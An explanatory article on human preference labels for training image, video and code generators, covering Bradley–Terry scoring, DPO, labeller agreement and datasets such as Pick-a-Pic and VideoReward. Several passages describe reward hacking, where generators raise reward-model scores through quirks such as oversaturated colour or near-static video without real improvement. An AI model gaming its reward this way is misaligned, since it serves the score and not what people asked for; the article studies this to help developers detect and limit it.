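# Human preference labels for generated images, video and code, including clinical plausibility and security flaws

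## Preference labels and why images, video and code are hard to judge

A preference label records that a person, called a labeller, judged one output of an AI model better than another, or equal to it, for the same request. Developers of models that generate images, video and computer code use these labels to train models towards outputs that people prefer, and to test whether one model is better than another. ChatGPT made the practice widely known as the "human feedback" in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training technique.

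Developers need preference labels because a generator's ordinary training has little to do with what its users want. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. They learn to do this from large collections of internet images to which developers have added noise. A model can become very good at removing noise and still draw four cups when the user asked for three. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong counts and colours among the common failures. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds inconsistent motion and structural errors. Nobody has a formula for a good picture, but people can usually say which of two is better, and they find that much easier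 than producing a good one.

### How a label is made

For example, a generator produces two pictures for the request "three red cups on a windowsill". A labeller sees both beside the request and picks one. The stored label consists of the request, the two pictures and the choice, often without the labeller's reason.

Some labellers are paid workers with written instructions, and others are ordinary users. Midjourney, an image-generation service, shows several pictures for every request, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that companies of this kind use users' selections to train their models further. Labels from either source work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer cannot collect one large set and reuse it for years.

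The form of the question varies. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on chatbots used an eight-point scale, which has no middle, so labellers had to favour one side. Much of this detail is lost before training. Anthropic's developers, for example, reduced each answer to "A" or "B". With labels reduced this way, a reluctant choice between two nearly identical pictures is recorded the same way as a strong preference.

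Lambert also points out that the chosen output is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. This matters a great deal for medical images and for code.

### From labels to a trained generator

The older way to use the labels is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would score a new output. Labellers give choices and not scores, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each output has a score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a labeller prefers one output to the other:

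P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose picture A has a score of 3 and picture B a score of 2. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 labellers in 100 will choose A. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 103 and 102 give the same result as 3 and 2. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that a picture is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

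For each labelled pair in training, the reward model scores both outputs, and the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the labeller's choice. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that small adjustments to the model then lower the average loss until the predicted win rates match those in the data as closely as the model allows.

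The finished reward model can score any number of new pictures without a person present. It scores the generator's pictures, and further training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. Without this penalty, training tends to exploit quirks in the reward model that raise the score without improving the picture. Lamba and colleagues discuss this failure, which is usually called reward hacking.

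Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. It uses the generator's own probabilities as scores. The score of an output is

r = β × log(probability under the generator in training / probability under a frozen copy of the original)

where β is a constant that controls how far the generator may drift. These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry formula. At the start the two generators are identical, both scores are 0 and the predicted preference is 0.50. Suppose that training then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the gap becomes 0.14 and the prediction rises to about 0.53. Training continues in that direction, raising the chosen output relative to the rejected one.

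These probabilities are easy to compute for code, which a language model writes piece by piece, but hard to compute for a diffusion model, because many paths from noise can end in the same picture. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes the standard workaround, in which developers apply the comparison to the whole path of noise removal and approximate the part they cannot calculate.

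Bradley–Terry is a simplification in either case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the plain formula cannot represent ties (extensions used for video can), assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, and reduces every quality of an output to one number. That single number hides the fact that the qualities are of quite different kinds.

### Taste, visible fact and hidden fact

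Labellers answer questions of taste, such as which picture is nicer; questions of visible fact, such as whether the picture shows three cups; and questions of hidden fact, which an ordinary viewer cannot answer from the output alone. An example of a hidden fact is whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the program do what its owner does not permit.

| | Image | Video | Code | What settles it |
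|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Which picture is nicer? | Which clip is more pleasant to watch? | Which program is more pleasant to use? | The labeller's opinion |
| Visible fact | Are there three cups? | Does the camera turn left as requested? | Does the button appear on the page? | A careful look at the output and the request |
| Hidden fact | Is the cell in this bone-marrow image of the right type? | Does this heart beat as a real one would? | Can a stranger read the customer records? | Expert knowledge, a test or an attack |

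Whether labellers can judge a fact by looking depends on their expertise. A specialist in blood diseases may easily recognise a cell type that most people cannot. Taste does not depend on expertise in this way, because a specialist cannot correct labellers about which picture they like.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives a philosophical basis for this distinction by separating three roles that chatbot labellers can have. They can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Whether a stated drug dose is correct is a matter of fact, so the labels are evidence, and developers should look for labellers who know about doses. Tone is a matter of style, with no fact for the labeller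 to get wrong, so Coyne would let developers follow their own preferences or those of their customers.

The Bradley–Terry formula does not record which quality labellers were judging. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization* uses the formula to describe preferences that may reflect aesthetic appeal, a match with the request or factual correctness, depending on the task. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A over B, the best-fitting score gap is about 1, whatever question they were asked.

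If the outputs are two pictures of a harbour and the question is which is nicer, that gap fairly reflects that most people like A better. If the question is which picture shows three cups, and A shows four in beautiful light, the 73 people who chose A were careless, and recounting the cups would prove it. A and B could also be two programs that look up a customer by name. Program A is tidier, but it inserts whatever the visitor types directly into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can read the whole customer list. If 73 labellers choose A, the reward model gives the unsafe program the higher score, and the generator learns to write more programs like it.

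Labels about facts still carry information, and many weak judgements can add up to a strong one. Coyne cites the Condorcet jury theorem in support of majority votes on matters of fact. If eleven independent labellers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time, and adding labellers improves it further. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding labellers makes it worse. Majority voting therefore helps only if a typical labeller is more often right than wrong about the fact in question. That is a safe assumption for counting three cups but not for spotting a vulnerability, particularly if the unsafe program is the more attractive one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in this kind of data, and suggests fact-checking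 and expert labels as remedies.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions of taste without any settled preference, much as respondents to opinion polls do. Labellers may make up a view on the spot, and a change of wording or order may change it. In their analysis of existing ratings of chatbot text, removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. They accept that the problem is smaller where one output is clearly better. When a label about taste is unreliable, the remedy is to ask the labeller again, perhaps in other words, but this does not help when the labeller cannot see a flaw in the output.

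On Coyne's argument, developers should stop asking labellers only "which is better?", because each labeller must then decide privately how much a wrong cell type should count against a sharp picture. Developers can instead collect separate labels for style and for accuracy, from different people, and combine them in different ways.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers often judge the quality of labels by how far labellers agree. Plain agreement is misleading, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

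kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. The first calls 6 abnormal and the second calls 9 abnormal. They agree on 6 abnormal and 11 normal recordings, or 17 of 20 (85%). By chance, both would say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, a total of 52%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

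Correcting for chance agreement matters most when reviewers are looking for something rare. If two reviewers read the same 20 programs and each reports one vulnerability, but in different programs, they agree on the 18 programs in which neither found anything. That is 90% agreement, but chance alone would produce 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

The meaning of a kappa value depends on the kind of question. A low kappa for "which harbour is nicer?" may show only that people have different tastes, and Coyne considers such statistics out of place where labels are supposed to represent a varied public. A low kappa for "is this cell type right?" means that some labellers are wrong. A high kappa does not show that the labels are correct, because two labellers who both overlook every vulnerability agree perfectly.

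### What images, video and code each add

Labellers can take in an image at a glance, so comparing images is quick but easy to do badly. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports an experiment in which people tried to tell generated images from real photographs, with viewing time varied at random. Accuracy on the generated images was 72% after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty. The gain was largest for functional faults, such as an object that could not work as drawn. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users were right only 54% of the time on a similar task, but accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, so the choice of images evidently matters a lot. Slower answers were again more accurate, but these users set their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful. Both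 studies tested whether people could spot fakes, not whether they could choose the better of two images. Still, if some faults take many seconds to notice, a labeller who clicks through pairs quickly will miss them.

Videos take longer to compare than images because a labeller has to watch one clip through and remember it while watching the other. Any single frame may also look perfect while the movement between frames is impossible. *WorldReward* (2026), which studies reward models for video generators that follow a requested camera path, used a test set of 760 pairs. Each clip has 184 frames at 15 frames a second, or about 12 seconds, so one person would need more than five hours to watch every clip once without pausing. Each camera path has 23 steps, which leaves about half a second for each, so a mistake in one step is easy to miss.

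Code differs from images and video because a labeller can run it or attack it as well as read it, and each gives different information. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a platform where people compare two programs by their source code and by what happens when they run. Running a program reveals some hidden facts, so a game that crashes at the first key press loses even if its source is elegant. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which analysed 4,731 conversations from the platform, points out that people's choices also depend on readability, ease of maintenance, efficiency and the look of the interface, which running the program does not fully capture.

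Running the program does not show that it is safe either. The customer look-up described above works correctly for every ordinary name, so a labeller who tries a few names will be satisfied. The flaw appears only when someone types what an attacker would type, which a labeller would think to do only if they already suspected the flaw. A static analyser, which looks for known patterns of error in code without running it, could flag the line that pastes the visitor's text into the database command. However, it can also raise false alarms, and it will miss flaws that match none of its patterns.

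## Labelling generated images

Most public label datasets for generated images record which of two pictures a person preferred. What a generator can learn from them depends largely on who made the choice and how many other people judged the same pair.

### Choosing between whole images

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. Users of its web app type a request, see two images and either pick one or call a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again until they change the request. In a pilot, showing two images with a tie button produced better engagement and agreement than showing four images or two without a tie button. The researchers trained on a version with 583,747 labels from 4,375 users. Researchers still use a later version, which has 851,293 pairs and 58,960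 requests according to *FestDPO* (2026).

A paid labeller who judges a stranger's request has to guess what that person had in mind, and so answers a slightly different question from the user's own. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict these users' choices, the predictions scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing. (Random guessing can beat 50% because the scoring gives half a point when only the guesser or only the user calls a tie.) PickScore, a reward model trained on the users' labels, scored 70.5%.

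For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) paid labellers to rate four to nine images per request for match with the request, fidelity and harmlessness, and then to rank them. Ranking takes less work than comparing each pair separately, because a ranking of four images gives 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. In two months, the labellers produced 136,892 comparisons from 8,878 requests.

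Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used the same approach in *Human Preference Score v2* to collect HPDv2, a dataset of 798,090 choices. They wanted to avoid the lopsided requests that users write. By their count, 4.7% of the distinct requests in Pick-a-Pic occur more than 50 times, and these account for 34.9% of the labels. In another public collection, about 15% of requests name the same artist, Greg Rutkowski, and many contain contradictory style words. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite these requests as plain sentences before labellers saw them. In the training set, a single labeller ranked each group of four images, so each of the 645,090 choices is one person's opinion. Labellers weighed attractiveness and the match to the request in a single choice.

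Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, asked 9 to 19 people to choose between the images in each pair. Their dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million choices over 1.08 million images, including images from newer generators and high-quality photographs from the internet. For images from Midjourney, they instead used choices that Midjourney's users had already made.

### Scores and marks on faults

A choice between two images doesn't record why the labeller made it. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected reasons for about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic to create RichHF-18K. Labellers clicked on every spot where an image was implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, or did not match the request. Each click covers a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. The labellers also marked the words of the request that the image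 had missed, and scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the request, aesthetics and overall quality. Three people judged each image, from a pool of 27 according to *ImageDoctor* (2025). The researchers averaged the scores and the clicked regions, and used a majority vote for the missed words.

They found that only about 10% of the images in Pick-a-Pic were free of implausible details, so many of its labels must compare two faulty images. The correlation between PickScore's output and the new scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.35 for match with the request, 0.13 for aesthetics and 0.01 for plausibility. Their own model, trained on the detailed labels, reached 0.69 for plausibility. The test is a little unfair to PickScore, because it covers images made for different requests and PickScore was trained only to compare images made for the same request. Still, the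 0.01 correlation suggests that PickScore learned very little about implausible details, such as malformed hands, from half a million choices.

Marks on regions, unlike choices between images, can also be used to train a model that predicts where a new image is faulty. A generator can then repaint only that part.

*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied separate scores to image editing, where a user supplies a picture and an instruction for changing it. Labellers scored seven edited versions of each picture from 1 to 4, once for following the instruction and once for visual quality, and these scores produced more than 200,000 preference pairs. When two edits tied overall because one followed the instruction better and the other looked better, the researchers entered the pair twice, with a different winner each time. In a model with a single overall score, these opposite labels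 pull the two edits' scores together, much as a tie would. The researchers report that entering these pairs twice made training steadier.

### How far labellers agree

Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs. The labellers in *ImageReward* agreed on 65.3%, and Xu and colleagues agreed with one another on 71.2% when they labelled images themselves.

How often labellers agree depends heavily on how different the two images are. In the test set of HPDv2, ten people ranked each group of images. They agreed 65.2% of the time when the images came from two successive versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, and 93.1% of the time when one came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, an earlier generator. An agreement figure therefore reflects the choice of images as much as the care of the labellers.

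Agreement also depends on the question. *EditReward* measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but counts ratings of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4. Alpha was 0.67 for following the instruction and 0.60 for visual quality. One would expect this order if following the instruction is mostly a visible fact and visual quality is partly a matter of taste.

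Measured agreement depends partly on how ties are treated. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), three people compared the same 400 pairs of images, with ties allowed. When two labellers both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time on average. With ties counted as a third answer, kappa was only 0.49.

Part of the difference comes from leaving out pairs that at least one labeller called a tie. For example, the first two labellers both chose an image on 351 of the 400 pairs and picked the same one on 298 of those (84.9%). At least one of them called a tie on the other 49 pairs, and both did on 6. Over all 400 pairs, they agreed on 304 (76.0%). The average for the three pairings of labellers is 75.6%.

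The rest comes from the correction for chance. Every pair set a newly trained generator against an older one, and all three labellers tended to favour the new one. The reported kappa of 0.49 implies that they would still have agreed about 52% of the time if they had answered at random in the same proportions, since (0.756 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.49. The 83.8% is the right measure of whether people with a preference share it, but it overstates the reliability of the whole set of labels.

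### Filtering by agreement

If several people judge each pair, developers can discard the pairs on which they disagree. Ma and colleagues describe the HPDv3 dataset as meeting 90% agreement, but they trained their reward model on pairs with a "confidence level" above 95%. If both figures refer to the share of labellers who chose the same image, both thresholds require nine labellers to be unanimous, because eight out of nine is only 89%. With 19 labellers, one can disagree under the 90% threshold but not under the 95% threshold.

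Requiring nine people to agree is very strict. If each labeller independently picks the better image with probability 0.8, all nine will pick it with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. If each picks it with probability 0.95, this rises to 63%.

| Chance that each labeller picks the more popular image | Two labellers agree | Nine labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 13% |
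| 0.95 | 91% | 63% |

The 0.80 row roughly matches what Wu and colleagues found in HPDv2 for similar generators, and the 0.95 row roughly matches their result for very different ones. If a dataset starts with 1,000 pairs of each kind, about 134 pairs from similar generators and 630 from very different ones remain. The share of pairs from similar generators falls from half to less than a fifth.

Filtering for unanimity removes careless labels, since one random click is enough to break it, but it also removes almost every pair that divides people by taste. If 60% of the public prefer a harbour in watercolour and 40% prefer it as a photograph, nine randomly chosen people will all agree only about 1% of the time, even if none of them makes a mistake. The remaining labels will therefore show far more agreement than there is among the public.

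Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split among labellers corresponds to a small gap between two images' scores. If the filter leaves only unanimous pairs, the labels contain no such splits, and the reward model can learn little about how to compare near-equal images, which are most of what a generator produces once it has improved.

Ma and colleagues also address doubtful labels with a reward model that predicts a range for each score instead of a single number, so it can treat some comparisons as uncertain. This raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's test labels from 70.6% with an ordinary ranking loss to 72.8%, but on their own filtered data only from 76.3% to 76.9%.

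Others think most comparisons provide too little information. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, cite a study in which training on a carefully selected 5% of the preference data produced a better generator than training on all of it. They argue that when two images differ in subject, layout and colour, it is hard to tell which difference mattered. They therefore pair each preferred image with slightly altered copies of itself and treat the copies as the losers. This is nearly the opposite of filtering by agreement, which favours pairs with large differences. The new pairs need no labeller, but this also means nobody has confirmed that people would prefer the original to each altered copy.

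### Training a diffusion model on the labels

Diffusion-DPO is the standard way to train a diffusion model directly on labelled pairs. It replaces the image probabilities in ordinary DPO with the model's error in predicting the noise added to an image. Roughly, the lower this error, the more probable the image is under the model.

For each training step, the computer takes a labelled pair, picks a random noise level and adds noise to both images. The generator in training and a frozen copy of the original then each try to predict that noise. Let E be the squared error of the generator in training and F that of the frozen copy, with the subscript w for the winning image and l for the losing one. The loss, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, write it in different symbols, is

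loss = −log σ(−βT × [(Ew − Fw) − (El − Fl)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The term Ew − Fw is negative if training has made the generator better than the frozen copy at the winning image, and El − Fl is positive if training has made it worse at the losing one. Both changes reduce the loss. Subtracting F keeps the loss from rewarding the generator for images that are easy for any model. T is the number of denoising steps, and β limits drift from the original, as in ordinary DPO. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds a weight that depends on the noise level.

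Suppose βT is 100 and all four errors start at 0.20. The bracket is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the generator's error falls to 0.19 on the winner and rises to 0.21 on the loser. The bracket is now −0.02, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the error on the winner had risen to 0.21 and the error on the loser to 0.23, the loss would still be 0.13, even though the generator had become worse at both images. The formula doesn't require the winner to be a good picture either.

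### Uniform style and the low ceiling of generated pairs

Chen and colleagues argue that preference labels can achieve only so much because nearly all the images in the usual datasets come from generators. The preferred images in Pick-a-Pic often have unnatural colours or garbled details. A label comparing two such images records which flaws people mind less, but gives the generator no example of an image without them.

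In one set of tests, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs with Diffusion-DPO raised the scores that reward models gave its images but lowered an automatic measure of image quality from 4.09 to 3.96. Training against reward models also raised predicted preference while making the style of the images more uniform. One likely reason is reward hacking. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to smooth, saturated pictures, the image generator can raise its score on any request by making the picture smoother and more saturated. Similarly, when Ma and colleagues used PickScore to choose the best image over several rounds, the colours became excessively saturated. Kirstain and colleagues had already noticed that PickScore sometimes favours the prettier image over the one that matches the request.

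As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose using real photographs as winners. They took professional photographs from HPDv3 and had an older generator repaint the most eye-catching part of each, which usually made it worse. The repainted copy serves as the loser in each pair. Direct comparison helps little at first because photographs differ so much from the generator's own output. The generator therefore learns to produce images more like the photographs before it learns from the pairs through Diffusion-DPO. Training with only 512 pairs raised the image-quality score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 4.09 to 4.26. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred its pictures to those of the baselines. Chen and colleagues also report more natural lighting and less uniform style when they applied this training to a generator that had already learned from reward models.

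It is less clear that photographs made the difference. When the researchers applied the same procedure to an older version of Stable Diffusion, using popular AI-generated images from the image-sharing site Civitai, the resulting model beat the one trained on photographs on all six automatic measures, including the reward model HPSv3 (8.67 against 7.33). This suggests that well-chosen winners and the two-stage training matter at least as much as using photographs. However, several of these measures are reward models trained mostly on generated images, so they may favour the generated look. HPSv3 has a different bias, because its training data includes the photographs used here. A larger comparison of the two approaches by human judges would be stronger evidence than any of these scores.

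Developers can train image models to get some visible facts right without using preference labels. Li and colleagues wrote programs that check the number, colour and position of simple shapes in a generated image, and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the results. The model then got 28.3% of these tasks entirely right, up from 2.8%. On ordinary requests without shapes, its win rate against the original version was 71.6% with the three labellers. Its predicted aesthetic score fell slightly, from 5.52 to 5.48, which is unsurprising because the reward takes no account of beauty.

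### Differences between labellers

All these methods combine many people's choices into a single training signal. Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user identifiers make it possible to separate its choices by person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to fit a separate reward for each of 631 users with many recorded choices, holding back 50 pairs per user for testing.

Combining people's preferences can go wrong even when each person is consistent. For example, three equally large groups might see the same scene as a watercolour, a photograph and a cartoon. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers the photograph, then the cartoon, then the watercolour, and the third prefers the cartoon, then the watercolour, then the photograph. Two thirds of people then prefer the watercolour to the photograph, two thirds the photograph to the cartoon, and two thirds the cartoon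 to the watercolour. Giving each image a single score can't reproduce these majority preferences. Hu and colleagues therefore drop the Bradley–Terry assumption, which relies on such scores, and train a generator to produce images that people prefer to those from its previous version.

The selection of labellers also favours a particular taste. To work on HPDv3, people had to match the choices of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This excludes people who click at random, who would pass less than 1% of the time, but it also excludes careful people whose taste differs from the artists'. The test would be a sensible check of competence if labellers were judging facts, but they are judging which images they prefer, so the screening partly determines the results.

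The best evidence on differences between social groups concerns safety. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 generated images and the prompts used to generate them. They recruited 637 labellers in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Labellers rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Each image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups.

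Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale that corrects for chance. But the researchers had deliberately chosen images that split earlier raters, so ordinary images would probably cause less disagreement. Average differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman gave a higher rating than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black labellers compared with White ones, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. These differences shrank when people judged the harm to others.

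Small average differences between groups can still change verdicts. The researchers simulated the usual practice of averaging five ratings per image, drawing the five either from one group or from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black labellers each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other panel usually passed as safe, about 5% or 6% of the 450 images in this category. White panels usually passed 17 images that the other panel flagged.

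Five raters trained in a safety policy had judged the same images earlier, and their majority verdict was "unsafe" for 24%. They missed many cases of bias that the DIVE labellers reported, but did better on violent and sexual images. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they cannot tell whether the policy or the raters' own experience explains the gap. The gap alone does not prove the trained raters wrong, because if their job was to apply the developer's rules, the rules may be at fault. If the labels are meant to represent the public, which is one of the roles Coyne describes, a panel that leaves out part of the public will give the wrong answer even if its members agree.

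## Labelling generated video

Many faults in generated video exist only as changes over time. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng et al., 2025) shows examples from the generators of early 2025. A frisbee rises before any hand touches it, a javelin throws up sand before it lands, and a rock gathers speed as it rolls uphill. In other examples, a sledgehammer deforms after the swing and a broken board appears out of nowhere. Other faults are brief. A hand that has six fingers for three frames, in a clip that runs at 24 frames a second, shows the fault for an eighth of a second.

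A labeller who compares two clips has to weigh faults that occur at different moments. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) cut pairs of five-second clips into one-second segments and asked labellers which clip was better in each. In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip won at least one segment, which a single label for the whole pair would not show.

It is less clear how much the labels suffer because labellers must remember one clip while watching the other. Wu and colleagues also used the majority verdict across segments as the verdict on the whole clip, and trained a generator on these verdicts. It performed about as well as one trained on ordinary whole-clip verdicts. If labellers often forgot what they had seen, the verdicts built from short segments should have worked better. The test is indirect because it compares trained generators rather than the labels themselves. Longer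 clips may also be harder to remember.

### Three questions about each pair

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, collected 182,000 labelled items, each with a request and two clips from different generators. They gathered 16,000 requests and used 12 generators to produce 108,000 clips of three to six seconds. Professional labellers, trained with written guidelines and reference examples, answered three questions about each pair, choosing either clip or a tie for each question.

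- Visual quality covers what a still frame can show, such as sharpness, detail and abnormal anatomy.
- Motion quality covers continuity between frames, agreement with physical laws, clean edges on moving objects, and whether anything much moves at all.
- Text alignment covers whether the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement match the request.

Three people judged each pair of clips, and a fourth decided when they disagreed. The labels can record that one clip looks better while the other has better motion, so the pair doesn't need to be entered twice, as it is for images in *EditReward*.

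Developers still differ in how much they separate these questions. For *GenRM-Flow* (2026), 40 trained labellers compared clips on motion quality alone. Removing labels with low agreement left 84,597 pairs. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) lists the same three qualities as Liu and colleagues, but its labellers gave one overall verdict of good, same or bad.

### Keeping the ties

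Liu and colleagues kept ties by extending the Bradley–Terry formula with a constant, θ, which is greater than 1 and sets how readily labellers call a tie:

P(A preferred) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + θ × exp(rB))

P(B preferred) = exp(rB) / (exp(rB) + θ × exp(rA))

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. If θ is 1, that probability is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Suppose θ is 2 and clip A scores one point more than clip B. Then A wins with probability 2.718/(2.718 + 2), or 57.6%, B wins with probability 1/(1 + 2 × 2.718), or 15.5%, and the other 26.9% are ties. Liu and colleagues set θ to 5. At that value, two clips with equal scores tie two times in three, and a tie is the most likely result until the gap in scores reaches about 1.5.

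Discarding ties makes weak preferences look strong. Suppose 80 of 100 labellers prefer video A to video B and 20 prefer B. For a second pair, 4 prefer A, 1 prefers B and 95 see no difference. Without the ties, A wins 80% of the time in both pairs, so the plain formula gives both the same score gap of 1.39.

If labellers are forced to choose and the 95 undecided ones guess at random, A wins about 51 or 52 times and the fitted gap is close to zero, which is reasonable. But they may instead choose based on some minor feature. If all 95 pick the clip with less movement because nothing in it looks wrong, the labels will show a strong preference for less movement, even though almost all the labellers were undecided.

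Liu and colleagues trained reward models with and without ties and tested them on a benchmark of about 26,500 newly labelled pairs from recent generators. The two kinds of model were almost equally accurate on pairs with a winner. When the models also had to identify ties, training on ties raised accuracy from 52.3% to 60.5% on visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% on motion quality.

The motion figures are less impressive than they look, because random scores reach 59.1% on the same test. This is apparently because about 59% of the motion labels are ties and the scoring method allows a model to rate every pair a tie. The reward model trained without ties was therefore hardly better than one that always rates pairs as ties. The share of ties also suggests that labellers often see no difference in how two clips move.

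### The reward model and the generator it trained

The reward model, VideoReward, gives each clip a separate score for each of the three qualities. It computes the visual and motion scores before processing the request, so the request can't affect them. In earlier designs, the same clip could receive different visual-quality scores for different requests.

Excluding ties, VideoReward matched the human label on 75.7% of benchmark pairs for visual quality, 74.7% for motion quality and 72.2% for text alignment. VideoScore, an older reward model trained mostly on short clips from early generators, matched 71.7% of labels on two-second clips but 50.2% on the new benchmark, no better than chance. Labels for video evidently go out of date quickly as generators improve.

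VideoReward can also miss brief faults because it samples only two frames per second. A fault that lasts an eighth of a second has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a sampled frame. If a labeller rejects a clip because of such a fault, the frames given to the reward model usually don't show it.

Liu and colleagues then averaged the three scores to choose winners and losers for training a video generator with a form of DPO. The generator uses rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion that predicts a direction from noise to data instead of the noise. The loss otherwise resembles the one for images. On one set of requests, the trained generator's clips beat the original's 91% of the time on visual quality, 81% on motion quality and 68% on text alignment.

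Those win rates come from VideoReward, which was also used to choose the training pairs, so they show mainly that training raised the scores it was meant to raise. Liu and colleagues report that human comparisons supported the result. A version with a weaker penalty for drift at high noise levels won 88% and 91% of comparisons on visual and motion quality but only 28% on text alignment, so it would have looked like a success on the first two scores alone. Liu and colleagues also warn that VideoReward may keep giving high scores to videos that people find markedly worse.

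### How labels train a generator towards still video

Generators make clean slow clips more easily than clean fast ones. In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on public human labels and found a strong negative correlation between its scores for movement and visual quality. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in labelling, where people often preferred a clean, nearly static clip to a moving one with flicker or distorted limbs.

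Suppose a user asks for a video of a dog running through surf. One clip shows a sharp, beautiful dog that barely moves, and the other shows a running dog whose legs blur together. If 70 of 100 labellers choose the first, its Bradley–Terry score is 0.85 higher. The labels don't show that these labellers chose the clip despite its stillness. If stillness predicts the winner in many such pairs, a reward model with a single overall score can reduce its error by rewarding stillness. Training the video generator to raise that score then makes dogs, waves and dancers move less, whatever the user requests.

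DPO can produce the same outcome without a reward model. Wu and colleagues asked people to judge 30,000 pairs and kept about 10,000 after removing ties. They trained a generator on these and tested it on 128 requests for difficult motion. Its visual quality score from an automatic evaluator rose from 0.192 to 0.371, while its score for the amount of movement fell from 0.680 to 0.535. On a second set of requests, another measure of movement fell from 83.7 to 72.6.

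A video generator's overall benchmark score can rise even when its movement score falls. Yang and colleagues tested VideoDPO, a method that takes its preferences from automatic quality scores rather than from people. It reduced a generator's movement score from 42.5 to 32.6 but raised its total score from 80.4 to 81.9.

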